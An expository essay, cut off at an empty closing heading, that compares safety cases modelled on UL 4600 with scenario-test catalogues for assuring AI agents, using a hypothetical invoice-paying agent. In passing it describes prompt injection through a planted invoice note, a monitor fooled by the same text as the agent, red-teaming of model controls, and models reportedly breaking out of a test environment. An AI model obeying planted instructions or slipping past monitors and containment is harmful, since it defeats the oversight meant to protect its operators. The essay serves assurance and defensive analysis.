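# Safety cases in the style of UL 4600 and scenario catalogues as ways of assuring AI agents

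## Tests, safety arguments and unlisted hazards: the background

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that chooses its own sequence of actions and carries them out through software tools. Before a company lets an agent work without a person watching each step, someone has to judge that it is safe enough. Engineers in other fields make that judgement in two main ways. They put the system through a fixed set of test situations with pass marks, or they write a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, attach the evidence, and ask an independent reviewer to look for flaws. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles that the American standards body UL (Underwriters Laboratories) first published in 2020, takes the second approach. It is unsettled whether makers of software agents should use safety arguments, tests, or both.

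Suppose a mid-sized company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, looks up purchase orders, schedules payments in the payment system and writes to suppliers when something does not match. It also has a shell (a command line on a company computer) for odd jobs such as converting files. Commercial products already come close to this. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, announced in August 2026 that its payment agent had prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of use. But a person or a separate system still has to approve the release of any money, the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. What would justify removing that approval?

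An older kind of invoice software is fairly easy to test. Such a program might take each invoice from an upload folder and check four things: whether the supplier is on file, whether a purchase order exists, whether the amounts agree, and whether the total is under a limit. Each check passes or fails, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 paths through the program, and testers can write a test for every one. They may still miss a bug inside a path, such as a misread decimal comma, but they know the program can only schedule a payment or hand the invoice to a clerk.

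Nobody can write that list for the agent. If it picks among 20 possible actions at each step and takes 30 steps to process an invoice, there are 20³⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁹. The true number is larger, because a shell command or an email can contain any text. The inputs are just as open-ended. *AutoDataBench* (2026) includes a simulated task in which an agent works through a company's payables queue and sends vendors the notices that company policy requires. The policy is in an email from the previous month, a spreadsheet takes precedence wherever the two disagree, and some of the email threads with vendors change what a vendor owes. Even a thousand such test cases would leave most of the possibilities untested.

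### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case, in the much-cited wording of a British defence standard, is "a structured argument, supported by evidence". Its purpose is to justify the judgement that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. UL 4600 takes its definition from the same defence standard, as Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. (Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was also chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, the company that worked with UL on the standard, so he is an interested party as well as an expert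 one.)

The three parts of a safety case are claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result or a log, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. One small piece of a safety case for the invoice agent might run:

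- Claim: the agent cannot send money to a bank account that the finance staff have not approved.
- Argument: the agent can move money only through the payment system, and the payment system refuses any account that is missing from the approved list.
- Evidence: the access settings of the payment system, and a log of several thousand attempts to pay unapproved accounts, all of which it refused.
- Defeater: the agent has a shell, and if a password for the approved list is stored on the same computer, the agent could add an account to the list itself.

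A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, might be wrong. This one defeats the claim until somebody answers it, perhaps by moving the password to a machine the agent cannot reach and adding a record of the change to the evidence. The several thousand refused payments do not answer it, because they all went through the normal payment route. The claim is also narrow. An agent that pays an approved supplier twice does not violate it, so a full safety case would need further claims about duplicates, amounts and the contents of outgoing email, all supporting a top claim that the agent is acceptably safe to run unattended.

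It would also have to specify the agent's operational design domain, which the automotive standard ISO 21448 defines as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". A car's domain might be motorways in dry weather, while the invoice agent's might be a list of mailboxes, currencies, suppliers and tools, with a ceiling on each payment. Koopman and Widen point out that older safety practice often relied on a human operator to stay within the limits, as when a pilot is expected to know not to take off into extreme weather. A driverless car has to refuse trips outside its domain by itself, and to do something acceptably safe when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside. An unattended invoice agent would likewise need an acceptably safe response if the payment system went down halfway through a batch.

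### Goals, rules and catalogues

Safety cases usually go with goal-based standards, which state what the developer must show but not how to show it. Prescriptive standards instead fix the tests, features or steps. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) give the example of a cliff edge, where a goal-based rule would require that people be prevented from falling over and a prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high. Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's aviation regulator, preferred goals, partly because a company that has installed the required rail has met its legal duty even if people keep falling, and partly because prescriptive rules tie developers to the engineering practice of the year the rules were written. They also recognised that goal-based standards leave the regulator to decide case by case how much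 argument and evidence is enough.

UL 4600 is mostly goal-based. It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, as UL's *Intent and key principles* makes clear, but it does prescribe the topics that a safety case must address. A British government paper, *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, found that regulators rarely use a purely goal-based or purely rule-based approach.

The prescriptive option for agents is a scenario catalogue, a fixed or slowly revised set of test situations with pass criteria. In ISO 21448 a scenario is, roughly, a sequence of scenes that unfolds over time, with goals, actions and events; *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the full wording. For a software agent, a scenario consists of a starting state, a task, any events during the task, and a rule for judging the result. *GreyZone* (2026) has one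 that suits the invoice agent well. A banking assistant is asked to pay a bill, and the note on the invoice contains a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. The tester records the account's transactions beforehand and then checks whether a payment went to the attacker instead of the vendor. The attack does not count as a success if the assistant only proposes the payment. Several hundred such scenarios, with a required score, would make a certification test, and benchmarks for agents already have much the same form.

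### Four classes of situation

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which is the full title of ISO 21448, deals with a vehicle that has no broken parts and still does something dangerous, because it misreads the road or because its specification left something out. The standard sorts situations by whether the system handles them safely and whether its developers know about them. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road-safety regulator based on an earlier version of the standard, set out the four classes that result:

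- Known safe: the developers have identified the situation and the system copes with it. For the invoice agent, this could be a one-page invoice that matches its purchase order.
- Known unsafe: the developers have identified the situation and the system does not cope, as with the planted note if the agent falls for it.
- Unknown unsafe: the system would behave dangerously, and its developers have not identified the situation.
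- Unknown safe: the system would cope with a situation that its developers never thought of. Nobody needs to go looking for these.

Safety work mostly involves moving situations up this list. Engineers find unknown unsafe situations through structured brainstorming, simulation, and driving on tracks and roads. Each one then becomes known unsafe, and a fix that is shown to work makes it known safe. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that the unknown unsafe class is unlikely ever to be empty. For agents, situations can also move down the list. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control, so a situation that was safe before an update may not be safe after it.

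Koopman gives a driving example of an unknown unsafe situation in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow raincoats are common, and road workers wear yellow so that drivers will see them. Anyone drawing up a test catalogue from the same fair-weather data would probably have left out yellow raincoats too.

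A comparable case for the invoice agent has to be invented. Suppose a supplier sends an attachment in a format the agent cannot open. The agent uses its shell to download a free conversion program, which sends the file to a public server to convert it and so puts the supplier's bank details on the internet. There is no attacker, each step is something a hurried office worker might do, and the agent would still pass every payment test. Once someone has written the example down, it is a known hazard, and a tester can add it to the catalogue.

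The unknown unsafe class is therefore the hardest to address. Developers can deal with known hazards one at a time. For unknown ones, ISO 21448 requires them to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Yet the standard contains no method for measuring how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios. The standard instead suggests 16 ways of evaluating the remaining risk.

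How much testing helps depends on how the unknown hazards are distributed. Koopman (2018) illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. Suppose a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers drive a billion test miles and fix whatever they see. They will see about 1,000 surprises. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the makers will see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the overall rate is the same, but nearly all of the 1,000 surprises will be of different kinds, and the makers will never see 99% of the kinds. Fixing the 1% they did see raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

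The figures are assumptions. On the next slide, Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the name for the pattern with very many rare kinds. By the time of the later essay, he expected that pattern for any vehicle on open roads. Whether it holds for invoices is an empirical question, and the answer could differ a good deal between an agent with a shell and one without.

### From vehicles to software agents

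UL wrote UL 4600 for vehicles. UL describes the standard as covering "fully autonomous systems that move", and its examples beyond cars are mining and farm machinery and small drones. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers safety arguments for vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), said that many of its items would apply to other types of autonomous system, but its drafters made no specific attempt to cover them. An invoice agent does not move, so applying UL 4600 to one means extending the standard by analogy, and nobody can certify the agent to the standard as it stands.

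The analogy between autonomous vehicles and AI agents holds in part. Both run without a human supervisor, depend on machine learning, and meet situations that nobody can list in advance. UL 4600 also counts damage to property as a loss, whereas the older automotive standard ISO 26262 counts only injury to people, so UL 4600's definition could be stretched slightly to cover money sent to the wrong account. Researchers have started to sketch safety cases for software agents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent. Its safety team must show that the risk of physical harm stays very low and that losses from faulty code stay below $10 million. The company already has an adequate safety case for code that humans write, so the team can focus on the new ways the agent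 might fail.

The analogy is weakest on attackers. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most of information security to other standards. This is a large omission for an agent that reads email from strangers and can pay them. Attackers also undermine Koopman's arithmetic, which treats surprises as chance events, because a fraudster who finds a rare weakness can send the same invoice every day.

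### Three positions and what divides them

Supporters of the argument-first position think an agent's developer should have to produce a reviewed safety case, with test results as one kind of evidence in it. Supporters of the catalogue-first position think an outside body should set the scenarios and pass marks, so that every agent takes the same tests and buyers can compare the scores. Those who want both would require the agent to pass the catalogue's tests and the developer to write a safety argument about whatever the catalogue leaves out.

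Much of the disagreement is about what finite tests show. Passing 1,000 scenarios shows how an agent handles those 1,000, but the catalogue-first position depends on those results also holding for invoices nobody has seen yet. The argument-first position is open to doubt about whether writing and reviewing an argument finds faults or only makes a system look well considered. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that critics see no robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way of regulating, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

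Feedback from real use may also arrive too late. ISO 21448 requires a plan for field monitoring before release, and UL 4600 relies on field experience to correct the safety case, so under both standards developers expect to learn about some hazards only after the system is in use. A software agent can take many actions before anyone notices a problem. Coupa's agent prepared its payments in 14 batches, averaging about 171 payments and $1.4 million each. If every payment in one batch had been wrong and the batch had been released without anyone's approval, roughly that much would have gone out before the first supplier complained.

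## What UL 4600 requires of a safety case

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The following month Michael Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, spoke about self-driving cars at a UL event. Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, then began discussing a possible standard with him, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Koopman became the lead technical contributor. UL assembled a panel of 31 experts from vehicle developers, insurers, universities, government and a consumer group. Uber's head of safety was one of the panel's first members. The panel approved the text after hundreds of comments, and UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020. The draft the panel voted on, dated 13 December 2019, is also public (UL, 2019) and differs from the first edition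 only in minor ways.

UL published a second edition in March 2022, revising the requirements for safety cases and risk assessment, among others. The third edition, published in March 2023, added coverage of driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It was still the current edition in June 2026. UL had expected to revise the standard about once a year but has done so less often.

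### The top-level claim and the topics beneath it

A UL 4600 safety case begins with a claim about the whole vehicle. Uber's claim was that its vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads", as its head of safety, Nat Beuse, told Mobility Engineering. The developer keeps breaking this claim into smaller ones until tests or analyses can support each one directly. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives the example "System avoids pedestrians" and splits it into three claims, that the car detects pedestrians, that it manoeuvres around those it has detected, and that it stops if it cannot manoeuvre.

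UL 4600 borrowed its definition of a safety case from the British defence standard. That definition ties the argument to one stated environment. Koopman (2024) has since proposed that the case must show that safety engineering has made the system meet a comprehensive set of safety constraints. The newer wording omits the stated environment, which makes sense for a vehicle whose surroundings will change after its release.

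The safety case also covers more than the vehicle. UL (2023) calls the thing under assessment the "item", because safety may depend on infrastructure and services outside the vehicle. A route planner that runs in the cloud is part of the item if it helps to control the vehicle.

Chapters 5 to 17 of the standard set out what the safety case must contain, and Koopman (2022) goes through them in order in *The UL 4600 Guidebook*. The table gives one requirement from each of seven chapters. Most of the examples come from *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). The perception example comes from the 2019 voting draft, as reported in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), and the passenger example comes from UL's list of changes for the second edition.

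| Chapter | Topic | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safety case | Measurements from use, where the original evidence is hard to reproduce |
| 6 | Risk assessment | A comparison of predicted risk with what later happened |
| 7 | Interaction with people | A way for an occupant to get out safely on demand |
| 8 | Autonomy functions | How often perception misses real objects and reports false ones |
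| 9 | Engineering process | A record of which component or version each safety measurement belongs to |
| 14 | Lifecycle | The risks of each software update |
| 16 | Metrics | Measurements that could show a claim to be false |

The remaining chapters deal with dependability, data and networking, testing, tools and bought-in components, maintenance, and assessment.

The perception example shows how the standard can be specific about evidence without setting a pass mark. Under Clause 8.4.1 of the draft, the developer must support the claim of acceptable perception with at least two figures, the false negative rate (real objects missed) and the false positive rate (objects reported that are not there). The developer may add other measures and must argue that the figures are good enough. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be acceptable in a car with two other kinds of sensor, provided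 those sensors do not miss the same people.

### Most of the standard is a list

Most of UL 4600 is a list. In the scope of the first edition, UL referred to "extensive prompt lists". Each clause states a requirement, followed by prompt elements, which are the particular things that the safety case should address. Koopman described the standard to Mobility Engineering as a list of "Did you think of that?" items. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

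Unlike a test scenario, a prompt leaves the developer to choose how to deal with a problem, as long as the argument deals with it somewhere. A scenario catalogue might include a stretch of new asphalt with a strip of tyre on it, and the car would pass if it braked or steered around the strip. To address the prompt, the developer could run that test, calculate from the sensor's specifications how far away the car can detect the strip, or show that hitting it at the car's top speed would do no serious harm. So the drafters objected to treating a list of passed tests as sufficient proof of safety, not to lists or tests themselves.

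The prompts come in four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. For example, Ratiu and colleagues note that the standard requires developers to back up hard-to-reproduce evidence with safety performance indicators, but only highly recommends that they use metrics to evaluate their safety culture. They also count a fifth label, "pitfall", for mistakes that developers are liable to make.

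One common mistake is to dismiss a hazard as unrealistic without any data. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of a developer who asserts that lightning could not strike a moving car, even though such strikes are on record. The developer has to include lightning in the risk analysis, which may well conclude that it is enough for the car to stop after a strike.

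### How a developer can leave something out

Developers using UL 4600 "only have to do the stuff that matters", according to Koopman. He said some companies misunderstood this when the first edition came out and assumed that they had to do everything in its 281 pages. Developers still have to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite the problem it raises. Often the easiest way is to exclude that problem from the operational design domain. The developer then has to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

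UL works through two examples. In the first, a developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. It can keep its cars off them with maps and geofences (virtual boundaries that the car will not cross). But a street being resurfaced may have no markings for a few days while traffic still uses it. The safety case therefore has to show that the developer will find out about roadworks quickly enough to keep its cars away.

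The second example is snow, which a company operating in a warm city can exclude from the operational design domain. Its cars then won't start a trip when snow is forecast, but unforecast snow may still begin during a trip. The developer has to show that the car can then end its trip by stopping in its lane. Stopping there is itself dangerous, since another driver may run into the car, so the developer also needs evidence from weather records that unforecast snow is rare enough in that city for the added risk to be acceptable.

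UL 4600's requirement to explain omissions is the hardest part of the standard to reproduce in a test catalogue. A catalogue for cars in a warm city would probably omit snow, and nobody would have to explain why.

### Self-assessment and independent assessment

The development team first reviews its own safety case, and then an independent assessor examines it. The first edition of UL 4600 called the team's review a self-audit, and later editions call it a self-assessment.

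Under the first edition of UL 4600, the assessor mainly checked whether the safety case was complete and whether each claim could be traced to its evidence, while the developer's own experts did the substantive technical review, according to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021). An assessor could therefore in principle have approved a complete and well-organised case with poor engineering in it. Under the second edition, the assessor also reviews the technical substance, Koopman wrote when it came out.

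The assessor must be independent of the development team but may work for the same company. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. In 2019, while the standard was still in draft, its designers argued that external assessment must be part of the approach, partly for transparency, but the published text does not require it. An in-house assessor may know the product better than an outsider would, but their salary comes from the company that wants to launch it.

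### Hazards that are not on the list

UL calls its long prompt lists non-exhaustive and describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Design teams are supposed to add whatever their own vehicle and domain need, so a developer could answer every prompt and still have an inadequate case. Nobody can prove that the case covers all hazards, so the developer can only argue that it covers enough of them. An assessor who thinks of another hazard can reject that argument.

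The lists can also grow. UL (2020) accepts proposals for changes from anyone at any time, and according to The Robot Report, the first edition covered feedback on the prompt elements. If one company's cars have trouble with an unlisted hazard, UL can add a prompt about it for every company.

For hazards that are still missing, the standard relies on measurement. Chapter 16 obliges developers to build safety performance indicators (SPIs) into the safety case, to collect data on breaches once the vehicles are in use, and to improve the vehicles in response. The first edition defined SPIs loosely, as performance metrics related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, tightened this, and Ratiu and colleagues quote the tighter wording as the standard's own. An SPI has three parts:

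- a metric, which somebody actually measures rather than calculates from theory;
- a threshold, with which the developer compares the metric;
- a claim in the safety case, which counts as false if the metric is on the wrong side of the threshold.

A measurement must have all of these to be an SPI. How smoothly a taxi takes corners is an ordinary performance figure unless a safety claim depends on it. A camera's error rate becomes an SPI only once the developer has specified what rate would be too high.

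Lagging SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading SPIs count events that tend to come before harm, such as missed detections or unexpected activations of a backup system. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging SPIs alone. It also highly recommends comparing the two over time, because a leading SPI that does not predict collisions gives false confidence.

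*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests attaching SPIs to assumptions about how often situations occur, partly to find edge cases that the developers did not know about. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car meets an object it cannot classify no more than once per 10,000 km. If the cars report such objects once per 2,000 km, the developers know that the assumption is wrong before they know which hazard they missed.

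### A breach without a crash

Suppose a company runs 200 driverless taxis that together cover a million kilometres a month. One claim in its safety case is that the cars give pedestrians enough room, which the company defines as passing within one metre of a pedestrian at more than 20 km/h no more than once per 100,000 km.

At that rate the fleet would log an average of ten close passes a month, so a single close pass doesn't show that the claim is false. Koopman and Kane make the same point about a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres, where only the whole fleet's history can show whether an incident was the one the budget allowed. The taxi company sets its threshold at 20 close passes a month, which a fleet that only just satisfied the claim would reach by chance about once in 300 months.

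One month the cars log 24. Nobody is hurt and nobody outside the company notices, but the SPI is in breach, so the claim that the cars give pedestrians enough room counts as false. Strictly, the count only makes the claim very unlikely, since a fleet that satisfied it would have a month like this about once in 8,000 months. The engineers review the recordings and find that 15 of the 24 happened next to parked delivery vans, because the cars are slow to detect people stepping out from behind open van doors, which no prompt or test had mentioned.

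The company can respond immediately by slowing the cars near parked vans or keeping them off streets with many deliveries. Ratiu and colleagues list both kinds of restriction, and in an extreme case the company would ground the fleet. Over the following weeks, engineers can retrain the detector on images of partly hidden people. They also have to repair the safety case, perhaps by adding a claim about partly hidden pedestrians and an SPI for it. The top-level claim may have been true throughout, since emergency braking may have kept the close passes from becoming collisions, but the argument for it was weaker than the company believed.

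The leading indicator is useful mostly because it saves time. If one close pass in 500 ends in a collision, a fleet with 24 close passes a month will have a collision about every 21 months. A company that counted only collisions would probably let the problem run for well over a year, and would then have only one accident to learn from.

The same example shows how an SPI can fail. The cars measure their distance from pedestrians with their own sensors, and a car that does not detect a pedestrian will not log a close pass, so the worst cases would be missing from the count. Ratiu and colleagues point out that although a breach falsifies the claim, the claim can also be false without one. They propose a second layer of monitors, called meta-SPIs. One of these would raise an alarm if losses occurred at the whole-vehicle level while every lower-level indicator still looked normal, since that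 would mean the company was measuring the wrong things. This check is sensible, but it only works after something has gone wrong. Koopman's examples of SPIs include the rate at which several sensors fail together, which would help earlier, provided that at least one sensor detected the pedestrian.

### Positive trust balance

Chapter 16 helps a company after release, but the company must first decide when to release the cars. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem with that decision. Before large-scale use begins, the company is supposed to be confident about how often the cars crash, but only large-scale use can provide that confidence.

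A common target for release is a "positive risk balance", which means that the cars do less harm than human drivers would. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that tries to demonstrate this with 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. A kind of event that occurs at random once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of never appearing in the road tests. One such kind of event adds little risk, but Koopman expects open roads to have a heavy tail containing a great many such kinds. If the road tests go perfectly, the company can honestly expect its cars to be safer than human drivers, but its margin of error will still be wide and include outcomes nobody would accept.

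Traditional safety engineering has no good answer to this, because it assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough and will need no further changes. Koopman and Wagner propose a "positive trust balance" instead. The company may release the cars on a reasonable expectation of safety if it has done four things:

- Practicable validation: it has analysed, simulated and tested as much as it reasonably can.
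- Engineering rigour: it has followed established practice wherever there is any. Conventional software should meet the existing automotive standards, and nobody should train a model on the data reserved for validating it.
- Field feedback: it monitors the cars through SPIs, investigates near misses as well as crashes, and fixes the causes.
- Safety culture: its managers take all this seriously when it costs time and money.

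The proposal depends on the last of these, even though it may look vague beside the others. A company could easily use field feedback as an excuse to launch early, arguing that a later update will fix any problems. Koopman and Wagner explicitly rule this out, along with releasing any car that the company suspects is unacceptably unsafe. They also suggest small pilot fleets to limit the harm while confidence is low.

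Under the proposal, the company needs less confidence on the day of release but accepts stricter monitoring afterwards. Other road users bear the remaining risk in the meantime and have no say in the arrangement. Whether the arrangement is a good one depends largely on how many near misses there are for each serious crash. With several hundred, as in the taxi example, the company can learn a lot before anyone gets hurt. Koopman and Wagner acknowledge that the approach depends on this ratio and that a company can always be unlucky. If a hazard leads straight to a crash without warning, field feedback will reveal it only through the crash.

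### What UL 4600 leaves open

UL 4600 sets no pass mark, no acceptable level of risk and no rules on when releasing a vehicle is ethical, as UL announced with the first edition. UL also excludes from the standard's scope what risk society should accept, liability, and the relative severity of different kinds of accident. Two companies could therefore both conform to UL 4600 while one tolerated twice as many crashes as the other. Each would have to state its target and argue for it, and the assessor could object but could not cite a figure from the standard.

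A regulator, an insurer or a court has to supply that figure instead. UL allows for this by letting other product standards incorporate UL 4600 and add their own requirements. In 2025, Koopman proposed adapting UL 4600 for regulators.

The standard also leaves out human supervision. It covers whether a car hands over control when it is supposed to, with the promised ten seconds of warning, but not whether ten seconds is long enough for a person to take over safely. It excludes road testing of prototypes to the extent that the safety argument relies on a person at the wheel. The Uber car in Tempe was a prototype under test with a safety driver on board, so the standard that came out of that accident would not have covered a central part of the test's safety argument.

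A company does not have to publish anything either. The assessment report states how far the company has met the standard's requirements, without giving the contents of the safety case, and the company need not show the case to anyone outside. There is no certification mark, and a company may conform without announcing it. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Some secrecy is understandable, since a full safety case would tell competitors much about how the vehicle works. But a buyer or an accident victim cannot read the argument, and if the assessor is an employee, it may be that nobody outside the company has read it.

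## The case for assuring software agents by argument

The reasons for preferring a reviewed argument to a list of tests apply at least as strongly to software agents as to vehicles. A driverless car can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, whereas an agent with a shell can do most of what a person at the same keyboard could do, and its owner may later give it more tools.

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's science agency, CSIRO, contrast AI with older engineering. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a precise specification and can work out in advance how its parts might fail. Developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. People discovered some weaknesses, including prompt injection, only when they tried models in conditions close to real use. A test catalogue fixed before then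 would have omitted one of the main threats to an agent that reads email from strangers.

The people writing a safety case cannot list the unknown situations either, but they can argue from limits that hold in any situation. A payment system that blocks payments to unapproved accounts will block them whether a fraudster has tricked the agent, the agent has misread a total, or something nobody thought of has happened.

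Those limits lie outside the model, so a test of the model alone misses them. Suppose a model obeys one planted instruction in 200, and two companies build invoice agents on it. The first company lets its agent pay any account up to $100,000. The second allows payments only to approved accounts, caps each at $5,000 and holds the money for a day so that staff can recall it. The model scores 99.5% in both cases. At the first company, an attacker who always asks for the maximum gains an average of $500 per attempt. At the second, the attacker must first get onto the approved list, and can then take at most $5,000 at a time, if nobody notices within a day. Habli and colleagues make the general point that an AI system usually combines models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators, so assuring it takes more than examining the model. A catalogue can test a whole installation too, but the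 score then applies to that installation, so other buyers learn less from it.

Writing an argument also brings out assumptions that a score can hide. Suppose the second company adds a monitor, a separate program that reads the agent's plans and blocks suspicious ones, and finds that the monitor misses one attack in 20. If the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, the company can multiply the two rates and conclude that one attack in 4,000 gets through. If both run on the same model, a note that fools one may well fool the other, and the true figure could be as bad as one in 200. The company can publish both scores without mentioning this. In a safety case, somebody has to support the claim that the agent and the monitor are independent, and a reviewer who learns that they share a model has a defeater for that claim.

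### Sketches, structures and templates

Two 2024 papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, extended safety cases to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Buhl and colleagues describe "inability arguments", which hold that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. Google DeepMind later made this kind of argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

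The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began its own programme in 2024, with two AI companies and several research groups as partners. It chose to write sketches, each of which covers part of a safety case in detail, even if the writers have to guess some details. AISI reasoned that reviewers can find holes in a detailed sketch more easily than in a high-level argument. One proposed sketch concerned a red team (people who attack a system to test it) trying to break the controls around a model. The sketch would have to specify where the model runs, which controls surround it, and whether the attackers may keep trying after a failure. The last detail matters because an attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

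AISI expected a full case to combine such results with mathematical and conceptual arguments and with evidence about the setting and the company. It also said that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. For the 2024 models, it thought tests showing a lack of dangerous capabilities were enough. That judgement is now out of date, because by July 2026 models at OpenAI were able to break out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

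Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, objected that work on frontier models had dealt almost exclusively with large-scale risks and had neglected the ordinary harm those models can do inside products. Their BIG argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) joins four arguments into one safety case. For the invoice agent, they would cover roughly the following:

- Ethics: how the company weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, for instance if extra fraud checks delay payments to small foreign suppliers.
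- The whole system: the hazards of the agent in its setting, and the controls on them, such as monitoring, backups and human oversight.
- Models trained for one purpose: for instance, a model that reads scanned invoices, with a justification of the data used to train and test it.
- The general-purpose model: what dangerous things the language model can do, and how well its guardrails hold up under tests, audits and red-teaming.

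The links between pieces of safety work matter as much as the pieces themselves. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The engineers respond by penalising the model for this during training. If the doctors' hazard list and the engineers' training plan are separate documents, a hazard can easily end up with no corresponding penalty, and neither group would notice.

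Lee and colleagues provide templates for writing such arguments. They sort claims into three types: assertions about the system, claims that hold under stated constraints, and claims about what the system can or cannot do. They name five types of argument. A company might argue for its invoice agent by demonstration (it passed the tests), by comparison (it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks), by cause (it cannot pay a stranger because the payment system checks the list), by risk (expected losses stay below $50,000 a year) or by norm (it follows the finance department's rules). Their seven families of evidence range from test results and expert judgement to formal proofs and records from use. The types can overlap, and a real safety case would mix them.

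Comparison is often the most practical of these, because many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. But Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines never went through formal certification. Showing that an agent does no worse than human clerks, for example, is reassuring only if someone has measured how often the clerks make mistakes.

They also propose a remedy for the secrecy that UL 4600 permits. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would validate each safety case, and a registry would keep the validated versions so that oversight organisations could compare systems and track changes. Lee and colleagues apply their templates to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. This shows that people can fill in the templates for a real system, but not that doing so made the system safer.

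### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case applies to one stated setting, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps this condition for frontier AI. A company that trains a general-purpose model does not know the setting, because its customers may use the model to pay invoices, tutor children or write control software. A single argument covering all these uses would probably be too vague to check.

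Habli and colleagues at York reply by dividing the work. They distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns the model apart from any one use, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a specific use, and the BIG argument connects the two. The model's developer would make the case for its capabilities and guardrails, while the company running the invoice agent would cover mailboxes, payments and staff, citing the developer's argument where needed. Training is also a particular context, which AISI's definition explicitly includes, and a developer knows far more about its own computers than about its customers' offices.

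This answer seems good enough for the invoice agent, because its owner knows the setting and needs only a few facts about the model from the developer, including a warning before the model changes. But some of the problem remains for the developer. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a company's discoveries can be stolen and used harmfully even if the company never deploys a dangerous model. Neither half of the York argument would necessarily cover that risk.

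### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

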